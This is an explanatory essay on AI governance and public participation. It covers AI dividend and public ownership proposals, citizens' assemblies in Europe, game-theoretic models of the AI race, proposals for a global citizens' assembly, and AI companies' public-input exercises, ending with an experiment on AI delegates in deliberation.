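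A shareholder has a property right, which is harder for a legislature to take away than next year's payment. But people may sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many of them quickly sold the vouchers for very little. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop a family from using the money in an emergency. And most small shareholders leave voting to fund managers, so owning shares may not give people much influence over a company.

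The proposals differ as follows. A dividend from a tax on AI profits is the simplest, because it leaves ownership alone.

| Proposal | Who would own the shares | Who would vote them | Who could change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders' bill | A federal fund | Seven commissioners | Congress and the president |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | A public fund | Still open | Probably Congress |
| Trump's voluntary stakes | The government, or children with accounts | Still open | The administration and the companies, or Congress for the accounts |
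| Newsom's national fund | A federal fund | Still open | Congress and the president |
| Universal basic capital | Individuals | Individuals or their fund managers | Congress, for future grants |
| Dividend from a profits tax | Existing shareholders | Existing shareholders | Congress and the president |

None of these proposals would give voters the binding power that Alaskans have over their fund's principal. The US has no national referendum, and even a federal constitutional amendment goes to the states for approval, not to a popular vote. Voters could have more power over a state fund. Californians, for example, can amend their constitution by petition, so they could protect both a fund and its dividend.

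### Thirty-eight dollars each

Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in one quarter, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct* (November 2026). At that rate, it would earn about $261 billion in a year. A dividend funded by 5% of that, or about $13 billion, would pay each of 340 million US residents about $38.

In general, the payment is

payment per person = tax rate × profits ÷ population.

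If profits grew tenfold, the payment would rise to about $384 without a new vote, and it would shrink if AI proved disappointing. People with very different forecasts could therefore agree on the rate now, as they could on a trigger rule. Alaska's 25% deposit works the same way.

But $38 wouldn't replace anyone's wages. To pay each person $1,000, a 5% tax would need $6.8 trillion in yearly profits, about 26 times what Nvidia currently earns. Taxing more companies would help, though probably not enough for now. Norway had a large windfall and has a small population, so its fund holds more than $390,000 for each citizen, according to Prospect. A US fund would need about $133 trillion to match that, or 19 times what Sanders expects to collect.

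Taxing only Nvidia would also be risky, because its profits come from building AI rather than using it. If companies finished most of their data centres just as AI began to replace large numbers of workers, Nvidia's profits could fall when people most needed the dividend. A tax on all companies that profit from AI would avoid some of this risk, but officials would have to decide how much of a bank's or supermarket's profit came from AI.

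### The oil belonged to the state

Alaska collected royalties because it owned the land that held the oil, so its voters were deciding what to do with money that already belonged to them collectively. Nvidia's profits belong to its shareholders, many of whom have already spent or borrowed against their gains, which makes the money concrete in a way that Alaska's oil money was not in 1976.

Sanders' bill answers this by calling AI a "public resource", on the grounds that its value comes from humanity's books, computer code, conversations and research. The argument has some merit, since language models would be useless without material that other people wrote. But much of that material came from outside the US, and the people who wrote it would get nothing from an American fund. The argument also applies poorly to Nvidia, which makes chips. Huang and Manning suggest, more narrowly, that companies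 could contribute shares in proportion to their use of publicly funded research, but it would be very hard to work out how much of a model's value came from, for example, a government grant in the 1980s.

A profits tax doesn't need either argument, because governments routinely tax profits from things they never owned. Ownership matters more when the government wants half of a company. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge the constitutionality of Sanders' bill. Adding five percentage points to the 21% federal tax on corporate profits would be much safer legally, though it would give the public no votes in the company.

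### Can the companies leave?

Unlike oil, which has to be extracted where it is found, an AI company can move its headquarters. Newsom, who opposes a California tax on billionaires, wrote that "wealth is movable" and that the fight belongs at the federal level, according to WTOP News' *Newsom urges a national ‘billionaires’ tax’ while fighting one in California* (2026). That is a good argument against leaving the matter to a single state, although companies can also move to another country.

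Sanders' bill would make it harder for American AI companies to avoid US tax by moving abroad. US tax law would still treat a foreign company that took over an American AI company as American if the AI company's former shareholders owned more than half of the buyer. The same would apply if the buyer's managers stayed mainly in the US, along with at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income. Companies with substantial business in their new country would be exempt, and the rules wouldn't cover companies founded abroad, such as in London or Singapore.

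A profits tax has a different problem. As Carvalho warned, a company can keep its staff in California and report its profits in a tax haven. Basing the tax on where the customers are would make shifting profits this way less useful.

Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that AI companies couldn't move all their researchers out of the state within months. He was writing about safety rules, but the point also applies to taxes. The objection that companies would leave to escape a new tax is therefore stronger if general AI is decades away than if it is very close, because they would have more time to move.

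### A payment instead of a say

The objection most relevant to public participation is that people might accept money and lose influence. Huang and Manning point out that governments answer to citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes. If AI companies paid for everything, most people would depend on a cheque that someone else could reduce. Vice President JD Vance has similarly criticised cash payments. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, he would rather give people "a seat at the bargaining table", though he didn't explain how they would get one.

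Alaska's experience partly supports this worry, since its residents couldn't stop the governor from halving their payment. But the dividend doesn't seem to have made them passive, and receiving a cheque every autumn gives them a reason to pay attention to the fund. Almost 185,000 people voted in the 1999 special election, compared with 114,000 who voted on the amendment in 1976. The population had grown in about the same proportion, so turnout was similar, even though 1976 was a presidential election year.

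They also have a reason to want it to grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) observes that a government that owns AI shares has the same incentive. Citizens who received an AI dividend would have it too. Under a 5% tax, a pause in AI development that halved Nvidia's profits would cost each resident about $19 a year, which few people would notice. Under Sanders' plan, a pause that halved the companies' share prices could cost each person around $515 a year. Sanders also wants Congress to pause advanced AI, but voters might be harder to persuade once they were receiving his dividend.

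## Citizens chosen by lot, from national panels to a proposed global assembly

Some advocates of slower AI development want to put the question of a pause to a panel of people chosen by lot, because voters who receive an AI dividend and politicians with donors in the industry might both resist one. Belgium and the European Commission have already asked such panels about AI. In September 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed a global one.

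### How the two draws work

Organisers normally hold two draws. They first send invitations to randomly chosen people or addresses, then draw the panel from those who volunteer, using quotas so that it matches the population in traits such as age, sex, region and education.

Belgium's panel on AI drew its 60 members from 16,000 invitations, according to Agence Europe (2024). In 2024, Taiwan's government sent 200,000 text messages inviting people to advise on fraudulent online adverts made with deepfakes; thousands volunteered, and a second draw picked 447 of them, according to *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, Tang's website.

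The example below uses the Belgian panel's first and last totals, but the other numbers are invented. It assumes that 35% of the population has a degree and that graduates are almost three times as likely as non-graduates to accept.

| Stage | Graduates | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 5,600 | 10,400 | 16,000 |
| Accept | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| Drawn for the panel | 21 | 39 | 60 |

Graduates make up 60% of the volunteers but only 35% of the panel, as they should. The drawback is that volunteers have unequal chances of a seat, about 4% for graduates and about 12% for everyone else.

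The first draw needs a good list. Since 2022, Belgium has allowed organisers to draw from its national register, Den Dooven (2024) reports. The EU has no equivalent, so recruiters for its 2026 panel went door to door in randomly selected places in all 27 member states, according to the European Commission's *Shaping the future of democracy in Europe*. That method depends on recruiters following the selection procedure. In 2018, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had to remove seven new members because a recruiter had found them by phone through personal contacts.

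#### The people who decline

The second draw corrects only for traits that the organisers ask about. Suppose 30% of people distrust the government, and 1% of them accept an invitation, compared with 4% of everyone else. 16,000 invitations would then produce 48 distrustful volunteers and 448 others. If distrust is equally common in every region, age group and level of education, quotas for those traits won't help, and a panel of 60 would have about six distrustful members when it should have 18. Sending more invitations wouldn't change the proportion, just as more comments wouldn't have helped the council in the data-centre example.

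Organisers can add a quota for attitudes, as Britain's climate assembly did in 2020 to give people who weren't worried about climate change their share of the seats. But a distrustful person who gives up three weekends to advise the government is probably unusual among distrustful people, so some bias remains. Paying members and covering childcare helps a different group, people who would like to come but can't afford to.

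A lottery still has a large advantage over an open call like Engaged California's. Only people who are invited can take part, so a campaign group or a company with a thousand AI agents can't flood the panel.

### From the briefing to the vote

A panel usually starts with briefings from experts and people with a stake in the subject. Members then work in small groups, where a facilitator tries to keep the most confident people from dominating the discussion. The groups' drafts go to the full panel for approval.

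The approval rule affects which recommendations a panel makes. At the Conference on the Future of Europe, the EU's first large exercise of this kind, a panel's recommendation needed 70% of the votes. If 90% of a panel wanted more lessons about AI in schools and 60% wanted a tax on robots, only the lessons would pass. A high threshold stops a narrow majority from speaking for everyone, but it favours uncontroversial recommendations over those on contested questions, such as how to distribute AI's profits.

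The percentages are also less precise than they look. Even if everyone invited took part, a random panel of 60 could easily differ from the population by 12 points in either direction, and a panel of 150 by eight. So a vote of 33 to 27 is weak evidence of which side the whole public would take after the same briefings. The members' reasons may be more useful to officials than the vote count.

### Belgium's panel on AI

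Belgium's foreign ministry organised its panel while the country held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate laws. The ministry chose the subject and asked what direction the EU should take on AI. The 60 members met over three weekends between 24 February and 21 April 2024. All were Belgian nationals, so foreign residents, more than a tenth of the population, could not be selected.

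On the last day the members approved a text with nine main messages, which the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) sets out. Several concern the economy:

- AI should help people without replacing them, and employers should use the time it saves to improve work and not simply to cut staff.
- Governments need to budget for continuous training, perhaps with money from a robot tax.
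- Monopolies in AI give a few companies too much power and could endanger democracy.
- Governments have to find new revenue for social security if people do fewer of the jobs.

The members said Europe pays for AI three times over, by buying foreign algorithms, losing income when those algorithms take over workers' tasks, and getting none of the foreign companies' profits. The panel reached this argument, which is similar to Carvalho's about tax havens, after a few days of discussion. The members also anticipated less obvious problems, such as governments raising the retirement age because AI had made work easier.

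The members were much less sure what to do. Their main message on the economy is largely a list of questions, including whether Europe needs different taxes. Six days was probably too little time to design a tax, though it was enough to identify the problem. The members used an estimate, which they attributed to the International Monetary Fund, that 7% of jobs would disappear. They also wrote that specialists had no accurate forecast of how work would change. None of the members' recommendations depended on when general AI would arrive.

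#### What came of it

The panel presented its results to politicians and companies on 25 May 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024). Belgium held a national election two weeks later, and its presidency ended on 30 June. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in December 2023, before the panel first met. Press Club Brussels Europe noted that panel members worried about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment, and that EU policy did not sufficiently address either.

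Officials responded mostly with praise. A vice-president of the European Commission called the members "innovators", and Mehr Demokratie's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* quotes the presidency's coordinator calling the panel "the ideal way to increase citizen involvement". No law or EU decision seems to have followed from the panel, although its members had written that they had done their bit and now expected decision-makers to do theirs. The members were surprised that Belgian media took so little interest.

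Two researchers who observed the panel think it had a more fundamental problem than timing. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) argue that it created an illusion of public influence while building support for policies that big technology companies had already shaped. In their view, the organisers' framing and emphasis on consensus left little room to challenge those policies. They also object that panels of "everyday citizens" push aside unions, parties and campaign groups. They add that the consultancies that run panels have lobbied for more of them.

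The criticism of the framing is only partly convincing. The members did echo official policy when they called for heavy investment in European AI, but no technology company would have written their passages on monopolies or a robot tax. The point about unions is stronger. A German works council can veto an employer's monitoring system, whereas the 60 Belgians had no way to make anyone act on their report.

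### The European panel of 2026

The European Commission has made such panels routine. It has held nine, with about 1,300 members in total, according to its *Share your views and help shape EU policies*. The latest dealt with "democratic resilience", which includes resistance to disinformation. About 150 people from all 27 EU countries took part, and interpreters let them speak in 24 languages, according to *European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience* by Missions Publiques, the consultancy that also ran the Belgian panel.

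Mehr Demokratie's *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy* reports that the panel first met in Brussels on 18–20 September 2026. Members held their second session online and returned to Brussels in November to finish 23 recommendations, which they handed to Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission. They could also draw on an online debate and more than 500 local events.

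AI was one of many topics. The Brussels Times divides the recommendations into four areas: lifelong learning and critical thinking, accountable institutions, "information and technology", and social cohesion. Any recommendations on AI most likely belong to the third, which covers reliable information, safer online spaces and media literacy. The members also discussed inequality, but none of the four areas is about jobs, wages or who owns AI companies. The Commission had asked about democracy, so the members had no particular reason to raise those subjects.

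The Commission says the recommendations will "inform" its work on democratic resilience, so their role is consultative. It is too early to tell what the Commission will do with them. Missions Publiques lists the project as running until November 2027, so there may be some follow-up.

### Why Ireland acted and France mostly didn't

Ireland has the best-known record of turning a panel's conclusions into law. A convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians recommended same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62% of voters approved it in a referendum two years later. A Citizens' Assembly of 99 people then spent five weekends on abortion. In April 2017, 64% of the members who voted wanted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, going further than most politicians had expected. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendation, and in a May 2018 referendum 66% of voters chose to repeal the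 constitutional amendment that had banned abortion in almost all cases.

Other Irish recommendations did worse. The government shelved the convention's proposal to lower the voting age to 16, and 73% of voters rejected its proposal to let people run for president at 21. In March 2024 voters also rejected two amendments on family and care based on a later assembly's recommendations, though the government had changed the wording.

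France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate had a much larger task. President Emmanuel Macron set it up after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. From October 2019 to June 2020, its 150 members worked out how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 in a socially just way. They made 149 proposals, which Macron had promised to pass on "without filter".

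Macron then rejected three of the proposals, including a 4% tax on large companies' dividends. Ministries and parliament weakened many others, and a constitutional amendment failed because the two houses couldn't agree on its wording. The government said it had adopted most of the proposals at least in part. In February 2021 the members rated the government's use of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

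The Irish and French assemblies differed mainly in what had to happen after they made their recommendations. Only a referendum can change Ireland's constitution, so the assembly's recommendation on abortion led to a single yes-or-no question that voters decided. Each French proposal had to get past a ministry, the cabinet and parliament. If each proposal had a 70% chance of passing each stage, only about 51 of the 149 would survive, even if nobody acted in bad faith. Many of the proposals also imposed costs on particular industries, which lobbied against them.

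Irish politicians had another reason to cooperate, because public opinion on marriage and abortion had been moving for years and an assembly let them act on it without having to lead. This makes it hard to know how much of the change the assemblies caused rather than merely made easier. Taiwan's panel on fraudulent adverts suggests that a referendum isn't essential, since the legislature passed a law on the problem in the same year. But the subject was narrow, and the government already wanted to act.

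A referendum also answers the most serious objection to panels. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher whom Petit and Oleart quote, calls panels a "shortcut" that requires everyone else to defer blindly to a few people they never chose. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* makes a similar complaint about Landemore's proposal to replace elected politicians with citizens chosen by lot. A referendum lets all voters decide for themselves whether to accept a panel's conclusion. British Columbia promised such a vote before its assembly on electoral reform met. In 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the assembly's proposal, just short of the 60% the government required.

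Most economic questions about AI look more like the French case than the Irish one. A robot tax would face much the same opponents as the dividend tax did and need as many officials to design it. Whether to ban superintelligence, as the Sanders and Casar bill would, is closer to a yes-or-no question, but neither the US nor the EU holds referendums.

### The race as a stag hunt

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI models and promised independent evaluators employee-like access to the company's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours, and Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right." More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already urged the US government to support an international slowdown.

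In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) explain why agreement among chief executives isn't enough. The companies are racing each other, and so are the American and Chinese governments. Each race intensifies the other, because "if we slow down, China wins" is the main argument that US companies and officials use against binding rules.

Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a situation that game theorists take from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag and eat for days, but only if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and the others then go hungry. All the hunters prefer the stag, so a hunter goes after the hare only out of fear that somebody else will.

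In this analogy, the stag represents developing AI slowly enough to make it safe, and the hare represents a temporary lead. The table gives illustrative payoffs for two companies, with company A's payoff first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does best by doing whatever B does. If B slows down, for example, A gets 4 by slowing down too and 3 by racing. Both companies slowing down and both racing are each stable once the companies expect it, so the result depends on trust. Let *p* be the chance, in A's view, that B will slow down. Slowing down is worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should slow down if *p* is above two-thirds.

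Trust gets harder as the group grows. Suppose A has five rivals who decide independently, and the hunt fails if any one of them races. A then needs to be about 92% confident that each one won't race.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance, rather than force, to cooperate. That assurance consists of verification that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace and a witness whom every side believes.

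#### Or a prisoner's dilemma?

Now suppose that racing while the other side slows down is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner gains a lasting advantage. Racing is then better whatever the other side does, and both end up with 2 when both could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, since a company certain that its rival would slow down would have even more to gain by racing.

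An editorial in the Taiwanese newspaper 經濟日報, *AI可以衝，治理不能慢*, treats the race between the US and China as having this form. It recommends a shared minimum of incident reports, tests and safety rules rather than a general slowdown. The chief executives' statements are some evidence for the stag hunt, though it is easy to say that one would slow down if others did. The evidence from governments points the other way. In 聯合新聞網's *陳冲談AI國際競賽*, the former Taiwanese premier Sean Chen says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent shares President Trump's opposition to a slowdown, and that Trump believes whoever wins the AI race wins everything.

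One such player is enough to prevent cooperation. If the US values a lead at 5, it will race whatever China does, and China's best reply is to race too, even if China would have preferred that both cooperate.

A deal could change the incentives to slow down. Dog Shirt Daily's *Yeah, No* summarises Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's argument that a deal would require the US to stop using chip restrictions to hold China back and to accept parity with it. This would make slowing down more attractive to China but less so to the US, which currently has the lead.

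Verification can help even in a prisoner's dilemma if the players meet repeatedly. Suppose two countries agree to slow down for ten quarters, which gives each a benefit of 4 a quarter, or 40 in total. If one secretly races, it gets 5 a quarter until the other notices, and then both race and get 2. The cheater's total is 38 if it stays hidden for six quarters and 41 if it stays hidden for seven, so complying is better if inspectors can catch cheating within six quarters. This fails if a six-month lead is enough to win permanently, which is what people with very short timelines fear.

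It also fails if nobody can tell who is racing. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier of AI. Tang argues that only part of AI should slow down, which would make the task harder. In an interview published by SayIt, *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compared AI tools to vehicles that range from bicycles to rockets, and said that safe ones such as translation should keep accelerating and should get the computing power that would otherwise go to the least understood systems. Inspectors would then have to know what each data centre was doing, which is much harder than counting chips.

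#### Would both sides believe an assembly?

Landemore and Tang want the global assembly to represent humanity's diversity and to be independent of both AI companies and national governments. They point out that evaluators can't reassure a rival government if the companies hire them and set the thresholds they judge by. Citizens chosen by lot could presumably set the thresholds themselves and question the evaluators in public.

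An assembly could make good verification more credible but couldn't replace it, because its members couldn't do the inspecting themselves. They would depend on evaluators for evidence, and developers can withhold some of it, as Anthropic did when it redacted the most important parts of METR's findings.

The global assembly's credibility isn't guaranteed. If 150 seats were allocated by population, about 26 members would come from China and six from the US. China's government would control whether recruiters could work freely there, and American officials might assume that it also influenced the Chinese members. Beijing would probably distrust a body that Taiwan's cyber ambassador had helped to design.

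A non-binding statement could still matter in a stag hunt. If a public and obviously fair process declared that everyone should slow down, and each side knew that the other had heard it, *p* might rise from 0.6 to 0.7, above the two-thirds that A needs. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same rise would not change A's choice. The case for an assembly without legal power therefore depends on Landemore and Tang being right about the payoffs.

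### Who would convene it, and who would listen?

The idea has been around for a while. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, proposed a global assembly alongside local ones. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month before the essay with Tang, gives a fuller plan in three stages:

1. Within months, AI companies use their chatbots to consult people around the world and produce a draft statement of what AI should and shouldn't do.
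2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Countries hold their own assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a final global assembly approves, changes or replaces the earlier text.

Landemore designed the stages for uncertain timelines. If general AI arrives soon, the world at least has the first draft, and if it arrives later, the slower stages can correct that draft. This is close to the hedging Ord recommends. But the fast stage relies on the AI companies, so on a short timeline people would have only the part least independent of those companies.

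The United Nations, the obvious choice, would convene the last stage. Its members are national governments, including the two that Landemore and Tang most want to restrain. Those two might not have to approve an assembly, since a coalition of other countries could pay for one.

Landemore doesn't expect the result to bind anyone legally. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. As she notes, many countries violate the declaration daily. It also took decades to gain influence, and forecasters such as Lifland and colleagues think there may be only a year or two. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or supplies of chips. The threat over chips would work faster, but governments would have to carry it out, and the US controls much of the supply.

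Tang addressed some of these problems in a Lawfare interview, *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026). According to Dog Shirt Daily's summary, Tang's main answer to the question of who would listen is that an assembly should name at the start who has to act on its recommendations. Tang also thinks AI companies should pay for evaluations by communities and publish what they do with public input. In Tang's view, AI can take over clerical work, but people should recruit the members, make the decisions and respond to them.

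Tang answered the complaint that assemblies are too slow for AI by saying that they should decide on outcomes, such as where a data centre may go or who is liable when a system fails. Those questions don't change with each new model. "Deliberation is slow in the way a constitution is slow," Tang said. This approach works well for liability or the siting of data centres, but less well for the pace of development, where the right answer depends on what the newest models can do. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could get round this by setting limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and afterwards reviewing whether they acted legitimately.

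A national body could have more direct power. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a panel of a hundred Americans, chosen by lot, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would pick three "constitutions", documents that describe how an AI model should behave, from drafts by companies, researchers and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. Companies could ignore all three, but the federal government would buy only models that followed one. This would give companies a reason to adopt a constitution without a treaty or a ban. It wouldn't slow AI development, though, because a model can follow a constitution and still be far more capable than the last one.

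### The Citizens' Track

A coalition of more than 30 organisations is working on a more modest way to bring citizens into international negotiations. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* describes its campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation a regular part of how governments discuss AI. Supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and Missions Publiques, which could expect some of the resulting work. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises the campaign's white paper, which argues that AI policy without public involvement will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash.

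Its main target is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The dialogue works alongside a scientific panel of 40 researchers. All 193 member states agreed to set up the panel, which published its first assessment on 1 July. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) explains that the panel supplies the evidence and the dialogue turns it into direction for policymakers. The process has a formal place for scientists but none for citizens chosen by lot.

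The campaign held events in Geneva around the meeting and launched its white paper there. On 31 July it published recommendations for including a citizens' track in the next dialogue, which suggests that governments hadn't accepted one at the first. It has announced no UN commitment since. In September it was running workshops in San Francisco, Washington and online to design a toolkit for communities to hold their own assemblies without waiting for permission.

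Part of what a global assembly would need already exists. In 2021 a group of nonprofits held an online assembly of 100 people from around the world before the UN climate summit in Glasgow, though the negotiators took little notice. A permanent version began in September 2024 with support from several governments, and its first subject was again climate change. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) proposes using it for AI. The next UN dialogue on AI is due in New York in 2027.

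## Public input run by AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each run public consultations, usually with about a thousand people. An AI company can act on the answers itself because it writes the rules for its own models, whereas supporters of a global assembly would have to find somebody willing to act on its conclusions. But the company can also choose the question and ignore any answer it doesn't like.

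### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a constitution, like the ones that Frazier's panel would choose from. In its 2023 method, a model compared two answers to a request and picked the one that better fitted a principle from the constitution. Training then made similar answers more likely. Anthropic employees had chosen the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes what happened when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked members of the public to choose them instead.

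About 1,000 US adults took part in 2023. A survey company recruited them to resemble the population in age, gender, income and geography, but they also had to have recently read about and discussed generative AI. In trial runs without this requirement, confused participants submitted statements unrelated to AI. The requirement probably made the answers more useful, but it excluded people who hadn't been following the subject, who can also lose their jobs to AI.

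The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 34 per participant. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, duplicate, irrelevant or technically infeasible. The organisers then combined the remaining 275 into a shorter list.

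Polis also sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, and a statement needed enough support in both to enter the public constitution. The statements that failed included one putting the common good above individual rights and another putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Like the 70% threshold at the Conference on the Future of Europe, this rule favours uncontroversial proposals, so a proposal on how to share AI's profits would probably have failed too.

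About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained two small models, one on each constitution. They did equally well on language and maths tests, and people found them equally helpful, but the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) believed the public's model was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. The comparison may understate the differences between the two constitutions' effects, because both models were trained on the same requests, and some of the public's principles had little to do with those requests.

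The public's model was only for research, but Anthropic did add one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models (Anthropic, *Claude 3 Model Card*, 2024). In January 2026 the company published a new 79-page constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It lists Anthropic employees, "several Claude models" and other contributors as authors, and thanks external reviewers. The law professor Gilad Abiri complains in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that the document doesn't mention the 2023 exercise and uses none of its lessons. Abiri finds Anthropic admirably open about its intentions, but argues that publishing a document doesn't make its authors accountable to the people it affects.

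### OpenAI asks about individual answers

OpenAI began with a 2023 grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, which paid outside teams to test ways of consulting the public. A set of notes also titled *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that Meta has run Community Forums and Google DeepMind a project called STELA. It warns that such projects need checks from civil society to be more than a performance. The Model Spec is OpenAI's equivalent of Claude's constitution. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said the company wanted much broader input in future.

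OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a fuller exercise that August. The company recruited about 1,000 people across 19 countries who could read English, a third of them in the US. Each participant looked at 5 to 20 requests that a user might make of a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. They did this without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI picked requests where people could reasonably disagree about the best answer.

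The company then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the model's rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, random rankings would match 50% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had been trained on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched participants' partly for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec.

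Where they disagreed, a researcher and a separate automated process each proposed changes to the document. The automated process was quicker but missed some things. In one conversation, for example, only the researcher recognized that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. Company staff reviewed the proposals, but OpenAI never asked participants whether the new wording matched what they had meant.

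One change OpenAI adopted concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the wording, which clarifies that a model may write political content for a broad audience regardless of the politician, party or campaign. OpenAI did not adopt two popular requests, as LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting voters on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI deferred this until it had worked on safeguards.

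The process took less than seven months, since the requests drew on a February version of the Model Spec and OpenAI announced its decisions on 27 August. That is quick, though it mostly produced clarification.

The newest work, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), is a dataset built from the same participants' comments. It turns about 15,000 criteria for good answers, some written by OpenAI and some by participants, into a way of scoring chatbots. In a follow-up with 982 people, individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, at about 75%. They could help a company find where its model's answers differ from what the public prefers, but nothing obliges the company to reduce those differences.

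### The questions nobody put

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked people what should happen to jobs, or who should own AI companies and receive their profits. In the 2023 exercise, a participant could have proposed that Anthropic give its shares to the public, but the moderators would probably have removed the proposal as irrelevant to a chatbot's behaviour.

OpenAI came closest to asking the public about an economic choice with a chatbot request that read "would universal basic income help the us economy?" Participants wanted the chatbot to cite real trials, give both sides and discuss whether people would work less, without hinting that poorer people are lazy. OpenAI learned how participants wanted a chatbot to discuss a basic income, but not whether any of them wanted a basic income.

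A Google DeepMind experiment published in November 2026 included economic policy as one of its six topics. Participants divided a budget among economic growth, laws that reserve work for people, higher taxes on AI companies, and a universal basic income. The result had no practical effect, and it is unclear what spending 20% of a budget on raising taxes would mean. Still, the experiment is the only company exercise covered here that asked people to choose between such policies. Like the others, it didn't rely on a forecast of general AI.

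### AI delegates

The experiment in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether AI could take part in a deliberation on someone's behalf. The paper calls its system "pluralistic agents", though "AI delegates" is a plainer description.

1. An AI agent interviews a person about the topic.
2. The agent joins a written discussion with four others, each of which represents someone else. Every agent sends one message per round.
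3. Another AI system, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy and revises it as the discussion goes on.

The researchers first tried this with 368 fictional characters instead of people. A language model invented the characters, giving them backgrounds typical of the US population, and agents represented them in 1,000 discussions about rules for large teams of AI agents. The agents always agreed in the earliest possible round. The characters found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies and in 69% of policies from groups they hadn't been in, so most of them would have got what they wanted without a delegate.

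#### Who gets their way?

To create more disagreement, the researchers switched to a task in which the group divided a budget among four priorities. They measured a character's influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one the character had wanted. Suppose a payroll clerk wants 40% for growth, 10% for protecting human work, 20% for taxes on AI companies and 30% for a basic income, and the group settles on 30%, 20%, 25% and 25%. The differences add up to 30 points, and the match is 100 minus half of that, or 85.

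The researchers ran 5,947 of these discussions and varied the instructions that the characters gave their agents. Characters had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences as numbers. Agents that spoke later in a round also had more influence. It made no difference whether an agent argued with logic or personal stories. Of the five models tested, Claude Opus 5 was the most influential and Mistral Large the least.

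A further 6,000 discussions, using only Google's Gemini models, give a sense of how large these effects were.

| Change | Gain in the match, in points |
|---|---|
| 10 more words per message | 0.36 |
| One step less cooperative, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 0.34 |
| Stating preferences as numbers | 2.45 |
| Speaking one place later | 0.44 |

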